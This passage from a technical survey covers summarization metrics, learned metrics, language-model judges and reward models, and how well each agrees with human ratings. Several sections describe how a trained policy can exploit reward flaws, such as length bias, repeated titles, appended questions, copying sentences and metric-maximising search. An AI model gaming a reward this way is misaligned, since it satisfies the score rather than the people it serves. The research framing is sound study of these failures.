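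### Beyond English news

Nearly all of these results concern English. ROUGE treats each distinct spelling as a separate word, which works tolerably in a language where nouns and verbs have few forms. In Russian, "dog" is "sobaka" as the subject of a sentence and "sobaku" as the direct object, so the word may not match in two summaries about the same dog. The same problem should arise in Turkish, which strings several endings together, but less often in Vietnamese, which uses hardly any.

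*Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) compared metrics with human judgments in eight languages, grouped as isolating, agglutinative, low-fusional and high-fusional. N-gram metrics had lower correlations in the fusional languages than in the isolating and agglutinative ones, and some correlations were negative. Changing how the text was split into units before counting raised the correlations considerably in fusional languages with many word forms, and could turn a negative correlation positive. Some of the poor performance of word overlap in these languages is therefore due to how the text is split into words.

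The type of text has had less attention. Dai and colleagues reviewed recent datasets for testing summarization metrics and found that most take their documents from news, with dialogue a distant second. They cite a study in which metrics that check a summary's facts against its source had correlations with human ratings of 0.45 to 0.59 on news, and between −0.03 and 0.11 on biomedical texts. That comparison was not about ROUGE, but a drop this large is a reason not to assume that ROUGE's record on CNN/DailyMail holds for medical or legal documents.

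## Learned metrics and language-model judges tested on human ratings

Researchers have built scores that avoid ROUGE's exact word matching, its dependence on a reference summary, or both. They have tested these scores, as they did ROUGE, against people's ratings.

### Trained or untrained, with or without a reference

Most of these scores can be classified by two properties. The first is whether the score comes from a model trained on human ratings, or from a fixed rule or a model built for another purpose. The second is whether it is reference-based or reference-free. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) attributes the growth of reference-free metrics to two problems: references cost money to collect, and in some tasks, such as replying in a conversation, it is hard to say what the reference should be.

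Whether a metric learns from human ratings is independent of whether it needs a reference. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trained a neural network on human ratings to score a candidate by comparing it with a reference. It cannot score anything without one, although people sometimes group it with the reference-free scores. The metrics in *SEAHORSE* (Clark, Rijhwani and colleagues, 2023) also learned from ratings, but they take only an article and its summary.

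| | Needs a reference | Needs only the source |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on human ratings | ROUGE, BERTScore | SummaQA, BLANC, QuestEval |
| Trained on human ratings | BLEURT | *SEAHORSE* metrics, reward models for summaries |

The user of a language-model judge can include a reference summary in the prompt or leave it out. The judge usually hasn't been trained on ratings of summaries, although companies train the underlying models on people's preferences among chatbot answers.

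The reward models of Böhm and colleagues and of OpenAI belong to the same category as the *SEAHORSE* metrics, but researchers have mostly studied reward models and learned metrics separately. A citation analysis in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) found that fewer than 10% of the papers cited in one field came from the other. OpenAI's summarization project, for instance, compared its raters' preferences with ROUGE but not with BERTScore or similar metrics. The evidence on learned metrics and reward models therefore comes from largely different experiments.

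### BERTScore

BERTScore keeps the reference and drops the exact matching. It relies on BERT, a language model that Google researchers trained to fill in hidden words. BERT turns each token of a text into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its neighbours, and tokens with similar uses get similar vectors. BERTScore pairs every token of the candidate with the most similar token of the reference and averages the similarities. This gives a precision, and pairing in the other direction gives a recall. For a reference with token vectors $\mathbf{r}_1, \dots, \mathbf{r}_m$ and a candidate with $\mathbf{c}_1, \dots, \mathbf{c}_k$,

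$$P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{i}\,\cos(\mathbf{c}_j, \mathbf{r}_i), \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,\cos(\mathbf{c}_j, \mathbf{r}_i)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and F1 combines $P$ and $R$ as it does in ROUGE. In the example of the dog and the postman, "attacked" would now get partial credit for matching "bit".

BERTScore is a large improvement on counting n-grams for translation, but its record for summarization is mixed. It beat ROUGE on the *SummEval* systems, yet did about as badly as ROUGE when Liu and colleagues' raters saw the article instead of the reference. Its softer matching still can't account for content that the reference leaves out.

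In *Summarization Metrics for Spanish and Basque* (Barnes, Perez and colleagues, 2025), experts rated five language models' summaries of 45 news articles in each language. For relevance, the precision version of BERTScore had a system-level Spearman correlation with the expert ratings of 0.74 in Basque and 0.80 in Spanish, while most ROUGE variants did poorly. For coherence, its lead over ROUGE-L was small, at 0.75 to 0.74 in Basque and 0.77 to 0.68 in Spanish. Neither metric was reliable for fluency, and both often showed opposite tendencies in the two languages.

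### How BLEURT learns from ratings

Sellam and colleagues also started from BERT, but they let human ratings determine what counts as similar. BERT takes the reference $r$ and the candidate $c$ as a single input with a special marker in front. The vector that it produces for the marker, $\mathbf{v}(r,c)$, depends on both texts, and one linear layer converts it into a predicted rating. Training on $N$ rated examples then adjusts this layer and BERT itself to reduce the squared error:

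$$\hat{y} = W\,\mathbf{v}(r,c) + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2$$

Learned metrics are hard to train because human ratings are scarce. For the 2017 edition of WMT, an annual contest for translation systems and the metrics that score them, Sellam and colleagues had 5,360 rated translations to train on. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters can fit so few examples closely and still fail on texts that differ from them. Translation systems also improve every year, so a metric trained on old ratings has to score texts that are better than any it has seen.

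To solve this, they added an intermediate stage of training on artificial pairs, made by altering 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia. They hid up to 15 words in some segments and had BERT fill the gaps, and they translated others into another language and back, which mostly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. They also deleted random words from about 30% of the results, because real systems sometimes cut sentences short. This produced about 6.5 million pairs of an original and an altered version.

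Nobody rated these pairs. Instead, BLEURT learned to predict nine signals that a computer can calculate for each pair:

- Three are existing metrics, namely BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore.
- Four are estimates, from translation models, of how likely one version is to turn into the other on a round trip through French or German.
- One is a classifier's estimate of whether the original implies the altered version, contradicts it or does neither.
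- One records whether the pair came from back-translation or from gap-filling.

Only after this stage did Sellam and colleagues train the network on human ratings.

BLEURT learns to imitate ROUGE before it is trained on human ratings, and this seems to do some harm. Sellam and colleagues tested each pre-training signal by using it alone and by leaving it out. On the 2017 data, BERTScore, the entailment classifier and the back-translation estimates improved the finished metric, while BLEU and ROUGE made it worse. They kept BLEU and ROUGE anyway because the two might agree better with human ratings on other tasks.

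The table gives the average Kendall's $\tau$ between each metric and the human ratings of individual translations into English. Each year's average covers seven source languages.

| Metric | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level BLEU | 0.324 | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| BERTScore, best version | 0.580 | 0.329 | 0.320 |
| BLEURT without artificial pairs | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.332 |
| BLEURT | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.338 |

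Excluding ties, BLEURT ordered about 81% of the 2017 pairs correctly, compared with 79% for BERTScore and 66% for BLEU. Most of the improvement over n-gram counting therefore came from comparing vectors, and training on ratings added a little more. In 2019, BLEURT and BERTScore tied on the contest's official measure. The metrics agreed less with human ratings after 2017, partly because those ratings were noisier. The 2017 organizers had averaged 15 scores for each translation, which made their ratings almost perfectly repeatable.

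The artificial pairs helped most when there were few ratings to learn from. In 2017 they raised $\tau$ from 0.568 to 0.610 for a smaller version of BLEURT, which then did better than the larger version trained without them. The gains shrank in later years, when there were more ratings.

Sellam and colleagues also tested whether BLEURT could score texts of higher quality than those it had learned from. They kept mostly low-rated translations for training and mostly high-rated ones for testing, and increased the separation until only 11.9% of the training ratings remained. Without the artificial pairs, BLEURT soon fell behind BERTScore and then behind BLEU, but with them it stayed ahead of both at every setting except the most extreme. All the metrics agreed less with people as the test translations got better. This problem is worse for a reward, because training is meant to make the policy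 write better texts than those the raters saw.

The paper's only other task is describing database entries in sentences. BLEURT trained on both the artificial pairs and the translation ratings, but on no ratings from this task, was about as good as BERTScore. A version trained directly on ratings from this task needed about a third of them to beat the older metrics on most measures.

None of these experiments involved summaries. A translation must convey everything in the source, so good translations of the same text share most of their content. But two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, and a metric that compares them will give a lower score for those differences even if it handles paraphrase well. Length may also be a problem, because one published version of BLEURT accepts at most 128 tokens, and a pair of ordinary CNN/DailyMail summaries can exceed that.

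### BLEURT as a reward for translation

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, tested BLEURT as a training reward for systems translating German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each source sentence, the system wrote ten candidate translations and the reward scored them against the reference. Training then raised the system's own score $s$ for the best candidate, $y^+$, relative to the worst, $y^-$, until the gap reached a margin $m$:

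$$\text{loss} = \max\big(0,\ m - s(y^+) + s(y^-)\big)$$

Shu and colleagues ran the same procedure with a smoothed version of BLEU as the reward, which raised BLEU by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. BLEURT was far easier to raise. Training for it increased its score by 11% to 80%, depending on the language, but lowered BLEU in three of the four languages. In Japanese, BLEU dropped from 28.8 to 20.8, which most researchers would take as a sign of a broken system.

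To test whether it was broken, crowd workers compared translations from German, Russian and Japanese while they could see the reference. Adequacy is how well the meaning matches, and coverage is how little is missing. The table gives the percentage of sentences on which each system won, and the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-trained against starting system | 24 to 22 | 21 to 21 | 23 to 17 |
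| BLEU-trained against starting system | 26 to 16 | 21 to 17 | 22 to 16 |
| BLEURT-trained against BLEU-trained | 27 to 23 | 23 to 23 | 25 to 22 |

The system trained on BLEURT had not collapsed, and it may have left out less than the starting system. But its lead over the system trained on BLEU is tiny. Each comparison used at most 150 sentences, so 27% to 23% is a difference of about six sentences. The BLEU-trained system had the clearest win over the starting system, on adequacy. In Japanese, where BLEURT training had changed about half the words, the workers slightly preferred the starting system on adequacy, by 29% to 26%.

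Shu and colleagues are more positive about BLEURT as a reward. They read 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores had fallen, and found 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. They conclude that the reward produced real improvements rather than meaningless text that happens to score well. Their sample is stronger evidence that the text was not meaningless than that it had improved. They also noticed that BLEURT could give quite different scores to two translations that differed only in a rare surname, a flaw that a model might learn to exploit with longer training.

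BLEURT was much better than BLEU at ranking translations, but human judges did not clearly prefer translations produced with BLEURT as the reward to those produced with BLEU. The experiment was small and tested only translation, so it doesn't settle how well a learned reward can work for summarization.

### Scores that need neither ratings nor references

Another group of metrics needs neither human ratings nor reference summaries and instead measures how useful a summary is for a task. SummaQA generates questions from the source document and checks how well a question-answering program can answer them from the summary alone. BLANC hides words in a sentence of the document and measures how much better a language model guesses them when it also has the summary. For example, the model is more likely to guess the hidden word "manhole" in an article if the summary mentions a manhole cover.

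In *Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used methods from educational testing to compare 16 metrics with the expert ratings in *SummEval*. SummaQA's scores reflected consistency but none of the other three qualities. They consider this a strength because users know what a high score means. SummaQA's correlation with consistency was only slightly lower than that of a judge based on GPT-4. But it would be a poor reward by itself because it doesn't measure whether a summary is readable or well organized.

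Simple statistics can also correlate surprisingly well with human ratings. In the Basque and Spanish data, summary length had correlations of −0.89 and −0.62 with relevance, so the experts found shorter summaries more relevant. The crowd workers in the CNN/DailyMail study by Liu and colleagues had tended to favor longer ones. Brevity matches the experts' ratings, but training a summarizer to maximize it would ruin the summarizer, because an empty summary would score highest.

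Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, object to all reference-free metrics as measures of progress. Their argument starts from what a summarizer does: it assigns a score to possible summaries $y$ of a document $x$ and searches for one with a high score. A reference-free metric $M(x,y)$ takes exactly the same inputs. Anyone can therefore turn it into a summarizer by searching for

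$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} M(x,y)$$

By definition, no system can score higher on the metric than that system. If a field adopted $M$ as its goal, the perfect system would already exist, and researchers would be building other systems to imitate it. The same method fails with a reference-based metric because the system has no access to the reference when it generates its output.

Finding the exact output that maximizes a metric is usually too slow, but faster approximations worked. Deutsch and colleagues used QuestEval, which generates questions from both the article and the summary and checks whether each text answers the questions drawn from the other. Starting from an empty summary, they repeatedly added whichever article sentence raised the QuestEval score most. The resulting summaries got higher QuestEval scores than every system in *SummEval* and in the Bhandari collection, but their ROUGE-2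 scores were among the lowest in the Bhandari collection. In a similar experiment on translation, they optimized a metric called Prism-src and got an English sentence about a man who has "one powerful cat". The German sentence said he had a hangover, but the word it used, *Kater*, also means "tomcat". Prism-src scored the mistranslation well above the correct reference.

Deutsch and colleagues' second objection is that reference-free metrics favour systems that resemble the model inside the metric. Nearly all the summarizers in both collections scored higher on QuestEval than the human-written references did. The version of QuestEval they used weights its questions with a model trained on CNN/DailyMail references, as the summarizers were. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that this model and the summarizers learned the same patterns. The bias was weaker in COMET-QE, a reference-free translation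 metric trained on human ratings, including ratings of human translations.

Some of this evidence is weaker for summaries than for translations. Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of their optimized summaries, so they used ROUGE instead to show that quality was mediocre. They also assume that the references are better than the systems' summaries, which is often false. Clark and colleagues' raters found that 54% of reference summaries contained only information from the article, compared with 69% of summaries by a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM. The references also captured the main ideas less often and were less concise, so a metric that scores machine summaries above references like these may be right.

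The argument about search doesn't depend on the quality of references. It is a reason not to rank systems with the score they were built to maximize. But a reference-free score is useful for best-of-N selection or training because it lets a system search for summaries that score highly, provided that people also like the summaries it finds.

### Training on ratings of summaries

Clark and colleagues collected a large set of human ratings of summaries, which BLEURT had lacked. It covers 96,645 summaries in six languages, written by eight models or taken from the references of four datasets. Paid, full-time annotators answered up to six yes-or-no questions about each summary. They saw only the summary for the first three questions and also saw the article for the rest. They never compared a summary with a reference.

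For each question, Clark and colleagues trained a separate 13-billion-parameter language model to output 1 for yes or 0 for no, given the article and summary. The table gives Pearson correlations with the annotators' answers on new articles, and how often two annotators gave the same answer.

| Question | Annotators agree | ROUGE-L with the article | Trained metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it comprehensible? | 93% | 0.04 | 0.52 |
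| Is it free of repetition? | 97% | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Is it grammatical? | 89% | −0.03 | 0.45 |
| Is all of it attributable to the article? | 73% | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Does it capture the main ideas? | 68% | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Is it concise? | 72% | 0.02 | 0.52 |

Clark and colleagues calculated ROUGE-L without references, using the overlap between the summary and the article, which mostly measures copying. The low ROUGE-L figures are therefore not evidence against ordinary ROUGE. A multilingual model trained to decide whether one text follows from another did better than ROUGE-L on attribution, reaching 0.43, but the trained metric was clearly better still at 0.59.

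The test articles were new, but the summaries came from the same group of systems as the training data, which makes the task easier. Two further tests used other people's ratings. On a set covering 45 languages, the attribution metric's correlation was 0.52, the same as that of a model trained on that set. For general quality, the correlation was only 0.15, against 0.35 for the model trained on the set, partly because the two groups of raters had answered different questions. On the consistency ratings in *SummEval*, a randomly chosen good summary scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one 87% of the time. The figure was 79% for an English model trained to check whether one text follows from another, and 57% for overlap with the article.

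A metric trained on summary ratings can work on new systems and even new languages, as long as the raters there interpret the rating question as the original raters did.

### Language-model judges

Language-model judges need no training on ratings of summaries, only a prompt. As they are used more and human evaluation becomes less common, their agreement with people matters more.

G-Eval, an early and influential method, prompts OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to rate one quality at a time. Xiao and colleagues compared how its GPT-4 version ranked 17 systems in *SummEval* with estimates of the experts' underlying opinions. For coherence, the two had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.65. ROUGE-1 reached a much lower 0.25 in the original *SummEval* study, although the two calculations differ in detail.

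But the coherence score had an even higher $\tau$, 0.75, with both fluency and relevance. The judge's scores appear to reflect a general impression of the summary, whichever quality the prompt names. The human ratings explain some of this overlap, since the experts barely separated coherence from relevance. They separated fluency more clearly, so their ratings explain less of the overlap between the judge's coherence and fluency scores. Scores based on a general impression may be good enough for ranking systems, but they are less useful for finding out what is wrong with one.

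ROUGE always gives the same result, but a language model's answers can vary. Xiao and colleagues also had the judges score the same summaries twice. For some judges, the two sets of system averages correlated below 0.9, the usual threshold for a reliable test. GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5. Averaging several runs reduces the problem but costs more. Scores for single summaries should vary more than these averages, which matters when those scores are used for selection or training.

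In Barnes and colleagues' test on Basque and Spanish, the judges were given a human-written reference along with the article, so the results don't show how well a judge does with the article alone. GPT-4o agreed with the experts better than any other judge or metric on four of five qualities in Basque, but on only one of five in Spanish. No judge had a correlation above 0.11 on consistency in Spanish. The Spanish summaries were nearly all good, with an average fluency of 4.8 out of 5, and such small differences are hard to rank, as they were for ROUGE. The open-weight judges generally did no better than the traditional metrics, and larger versions did no better than smaller ones.

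Gehrmann compared prompted judges with a trained metric on the attribution question from *SEAHORSE*. The judges received the same instructions as the human annotators and answered yes or no. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers correlated with the annotators' at 0.50, and those of GPT-4o and GPT-5 at 0.47. All three scored above the text-inference model (0.43) but below the trained metric (0.59), which Clark and colleagues had built two years earlier on a much older language model.

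This comparison may mix two sets of summaries. Gehrmann ran the judges on 7,793 of the 18,330 test summaries because one of the source datasets was unavailable, while 0.59 is the same figure that Clark and colleagues reported for the full test set. Yes-or-no answers also carry less information than graded scores, which can lower a correlation. The judges matched the annotators' answers 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as two annotators matched each other. The trained metric may lead partly because it learned these annotators' habits. Gehrmann similarly suggested that quirks in the annotations held the judges back.

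Other comparisons are just as divided. Gehrmann cites one 2025 study in which judges outperformed dedicated metrics in a similar setting, and another that found low correlations between judges and people for summarization. On difficult pairs of English-to-Chinese translations, a small trained metric from 2022 picked the translation that people preferred in 86% of cases, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. On Chinese-to-English pairs, the metric was right in 59% of cases and GPT-4o in 77%. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so newer judges may score higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

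Some known biases of language-model judges matter more for training than for comparison. Gehrmann's survey lists a preference for longer answers, a preference for style over content, and sensitivity to the order in which the options appear. Randomizing the order addresses the order sensitivity. The length preference is more serious when the judge provides the reward for summaries, because a policy can raise its reward simply by writing more.

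## Reward models for summaries and how well they predict human choices

A reward model, like a learned metric, takes a text and returns a number, but it can serve a narrower purpose. Böhm and colleagues drew this distinction when they set out to learn a reward for summarization. An evaluation metric should rank summaries at every level of quality, handle both extractive and abstractive ones, and work in more than one genre. A reward can specialize in a single task, and it mainly needs to separate the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones. Confusing a bad summary with a terrible one does little harm, because training makes both less likely.

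So a reward need not be general, but its task is still hard, as ROUGE-2's failure to single out the top-rated summaries showed. The roles of metrics and reward models have also changed since 2019. Gehrmann describes metrics as specialized and reward models as broad, because developers now use reward models to train chatbots on many tasks at once.

### A reward learned from 2,500 rated summaries

Böhm and colleagues trained their reward on the same 2,500 human-rated summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles that they had used to test ROUGE. In the most accurate version, BERT converts the article and the summary into one vector each. BERT can process at most 512 tokens at a time, so it handles longer texts in overlapping windows. A small network with one hidden layer takes the two vectors, joined end to end, and outputs the score. Training adjusts only this small network, because 2,500 examples are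 few for a model of BERT's size and retraining BERT would have taken a lot of computing.

They tried two training objectives. One treats the task as regression and minimizes the squared difference between the model's score and the average human rating. The other looks only at which summary people rated higher. Five summaries of an article form ten pairs, and for each pair the model's scores $r_i$ and $r_j$ imply a probability that summary $i$ is the better one:

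$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

The preference loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the summary with the higher human rating. Unlike regression, it does not penalize a model that ranks every summary correctly but scores them all too high. This suits a reward, because training mostly depends on how summaries compare with one another.

They used five-fold cross-validation to test the reward on summaries it had not been trained on. Each of the five runs held out a different fifth of the data for testing and used 64% for training and 16% for validation. The table gives averages over the five runs, with ROUGE-1 for comparison. A "good" summary is again one that raters scored well, both on its own and against the other four summaries.

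| Score | Spearman's ρ | Picks that were good | Good summaries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 39.2% | 42.8% |
| Learned, simpler word vectors, preference loss | 0.354 | 50.2% | 55.6% |
| Learned, BERT, regression loss | 0.487 | 54.4% | 59.7% |
| Learned, BERT, preference loss | 0.505 | 55.6% | 60.8% |

The choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice of loss, which made little difference. Without BERT, the same kind of network correlated with human ratings only slightly better than ROUGE-1 did, so the model needed a good representation of the text as well as human ratings to learn from. A hand-designed formula that rewards sentences for resembling the article and penalizes them for resembling each other reached 0.396 at best. Earlier researchers had trained scores on ratings from the TAC contests using hand-picked features, but without a reference summary those scores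 correlated with human ratings less well than ROUGE did.

Even the best version picked wrongly 44% of the time. The test also favored the network, because every summary in training and testing came from one of four neural systems or from the reference writers. The network could therefore gain accuracy by learning whose style raters tended to like. That would not help it choose between two summaries from the same system, and cross-validation on this dataset can't show how much of the correlation came from learning those preferences.

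### Which judgments the model learns from

A reward model can predict its raters' choices well and still be a bad guide if the raters reward the wrong thing. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, around the time Böhm's group was working on its reward. They found that people struggled to give consistent, finely graded scores, so they showed raters four summaries and asked for the best one. Their reward model started from a 774-million-parameter language model and learned from up to 60,000 such choices. A policy trained on it became what they call a "smart copier", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

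The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true, so copying is a safe strategy, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked for copying because it was quick. On Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of the four-way choices but with the hired raters on only 46%, where chance is 25%. The researchers found the mismatch by comparing the raters' choices with their own, and testing the reward model on more choices by the same raters would not have exposed it.

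The team blamed part of the trouble on collecting judgments continuously while the policy was training, which left little time to catch careless work. For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they understood from each one without having seen the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss. They then marked their preference on a 9-point scale, from certain that one summary was better to certain that the other was.

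The 77% agreement between raters and researchers in this project comes from pairs written by one supervised model, for which the most data existed. Across all the training comparisons, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time (±3 points) and with each other 72% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. A majority vote of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. But the team usually paid for only one judgment per pair, preferring more pairs to more reliable labels. This choice seems to have been sensible, since leaving out low-confidence judgments made the reward model worse and leaving out the less reliable raters did not help.

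The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons. In about 44% of them, one of the two summaries is the Reddit user's own. In about 41%, the same model wrote both. The rest compare summaries from different models. Across the dataset, several thousand pairs include summaries from policies trained with earlier reward models, so each new reward model could learn from the kinds of summaries that earlier ones had rewarded.

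### A summarizer that outputs a number

Böhm and colleagues had put a small network on top of a frozen language model. Stiennon and colleagues instead started with a supervised model that could already summarize Reddit posts, added a linear layer that turns its internal state into a single number, and trained the result on the comparisons. They built versions with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The score is the number at the last position, after the whole post and summary. In an open reproduction of the project, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) found that the numbers at earlier positions are nearly always negative and aren't valid rewards, so the model doesn't grade a half-finished summary.

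If a rater preferred summary $y_w$ of post $x$ to summary $y_l$, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $r_\theta$ is the model's score and the average runs over all comparisons. This is the same preference loss that Böhm and colleagues used, because $e^{r_i}/(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})$ equals $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model.

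Suppose the model gives one summary a score of 1.2 and the other 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% probability that a rater will prefer the first summary. The loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$ if the rater picks the first summary and $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$ if the rater picks the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has a size of 0.31 when the rater agrees with the model and 0.69 when the rater disagrees, so the correction to the scores is more than twice as large after a disagreement.

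The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. To fix a zero point, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the finished model's scores so that the reference summaries average 0. The difference between two summaries' scores determines the predicted odds that one is preferred to the other. The reference summaries the team removed from the dataset, mostly because of their length, scored more than 0.5 lower on average than the ones it kept, which makes their predicted odds of winning a comparison about 1.6 times worse.

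### Two summaries from the same model

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often various scores were higher for the summary that a rater preferred. For every pair in the table, one model wrote both summaries with the same amount of randomness. The first three rows cover Reddit posts, and "length" means always choosing the longer summary.

| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | Length | 6.7B reward model | Second rater |
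|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B trained on human feedback | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B supervised, on CNN/DailyMail | 55.2% | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

The standard errors are 1 to 2 points for the reward model and up to about 2 for ROUGE and length. They are larger for the second rater, reaching 5.9 points in the third row, because few pairs had several ratings.

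Two summaries from the same model are hard to rank because they often have nearly the same content. A metric also can't rely on style to tell them apart, as it can when the summaries come from two systems and one is usually better. Even the researchers agreed with one another on only about 65% of pairs sampled from one policy trained by reinforcement learning, compared with about 80% when they judged a supervised model's summary against the reference. Same-model pairs are still the relevant test for a reward model, since best-of-N and reinforcement learning both work by comparing outputs of the same model.

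On the supervised models' summaries, ROUGE predicted human choices slightly better than chance, and the reward model was clearly better than ROUGE. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3B model, the reward model agreed with the researchers 78.0% of the time, about as often as the hired raters did (77.7%), compared with 59.1% for ROUGE. This is some evidence that the reward model had learned the intended idea of quality and not just the raters' habits. Ziegler and colleagues could not have said the same of their reward model.

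ROUGE's accuracy fell to chance on summaries from the policy trained on human feedback, partly because these pairs were harder to judge. The reward model's accuracy also fell, by 8.5 points between the first row and the third, and agreement between raters dropped by a similar amount. ROUGE started only 7.7 points above chance. If that lead had shrunk in the same proportion as the reward model's, ROUGE would have scored about 54.5%. Its actual score is about two standard errors lower.

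A likely explanation for the rest is that people preferred this policy's summaries to the references more often than not, and when a summary is already better than the reference, resembling the reference is no longer a sign of quality. The probability that the 6.7B supervised model assigns to a summary, which measures how closely the summary fits what reference writers tend to write, shows the same pattern. It matched the raters' choice in 61.9% of pairs in the first row and 47.3% in the third.

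The third row is also an unfavourable test for the reward model, because the policy had been trained to raise that model's score. Training had presumably removed many of the faults the reward model could detect, leaving differences to which it was less sensitive. The reward model still picked the raters' choice in 62.3% of cases.

The reward model agreed with a rater about as often as a second rater did, but this is not the most that a score could achieve. Suppose one summary in each pair really is better, and each rater independently identifies it with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability

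$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and the 68.6% agreement in the first row gives $p \approx 0.80$. A perfect score would match a single rater about 80% of the time, so 70.8% leaves considerable room for improvement. (The same $p$ implies that the majority of three raters should match a fourth in 74% of cases. The measured figure, for groups of three or more, was 74.4%.) If some pairs are harder than others, the ceiling is a little lower. The reward model ties with a second rater partly because it is compared with one noisy opinion, and it avoids adding the noise of another.

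In the news row, the reward model agreed with raters almost as often as they agreed with each other, although it had trained only on Reddit posts. Always choosing the longer summary would have matched the raters' choices in 62.4% of those pairs. The reward model chose the longer summary in 64.7% of the news pairs, compared with 54.3% of the 1.3B model's Reddit pairs. Up to three-quarters of its lead over chance on news could therefore come from favoring longer summaries, as the raters also did.

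### Summaries altered on purpose

Agreement rates measure how often a reward model matches human choices, but not which features of a summary affect its score. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues built pairs in which one summary should score higher. The table gives the share of pairs in which each reward model scored that summary higher.

| Should win | Should lose | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
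| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Title of the post | Same title, twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

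The reward models almost always give a lower score to a summary that swaps who did what to whom, an error that barely lowered the ROUGE score of the false summary about the dog and the postman. They score shuffled sentences higher than the original order in a quarter of comparisons, which is mediocre by the standard of someone who reads English.

The last two rows show failures that a policy could exploit. Repeating the title adds no information, but the 6.7B model scored the repeated version higher in about 42% of cases, a worse result than the smaller model's. The 1.3B model usually scored a summary higher when a pointless request for advice was added to the end. The forum in this test is for telling embarrassing stories, and people who post there are not asking for advice. About 60% of the Reddit posts come from two relationship forums, where a summary often should include a question,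 so the small model may have learned to favor questions whether or not they suit the post.

In another test, raters edited summaries to improve them, and different raters compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. People preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model scored it higher 83.7% of the time. However, the model was biased toward longer summaries. When the edit made the summary longer, the model scored the edited version higher in 89.2% of cases and people preferred it in 88.6%. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred the edited version in 76.2% of cases, but the model scored it higher in only 66.0%. (The paper's main text gives slightly different figures, with a larger gap for the shorter edits.) Training a policy on this reward therefore encourages it to write more than readers want, within any length limit that applies.

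Two of the published edits show that the reward model responds to small changes in wording but can misjudge them. In one, a rater corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her" in a summary about a crush, and the reward rose by 0.64. That corresponds to a predicted 65% preference for the corrected version, which is weak for a change that reverses the meaning. In the other, where a friend had smashed the writer's phone, a rater changed the loss of "a good friend" to the loss of "a good phone", and the reward fell by 0.64.

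### More comparisons and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues also trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the amount of data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. If the trend for data continued, gaining five more points would take around 1.5 million comparisons, and raters had already spent thousands of hours on the existing dataset. A larger model needs no new comparisons, though it takes more computation to train and run.

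Huang and colleagues found a similar effect of model size in their open reproduction. They trained reward models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on the comparisons OpenAI released. They ran each size four times with different random seeds.

| Size of reward model | Accuracy on Reddit posts | Accuracy on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% |
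| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% |

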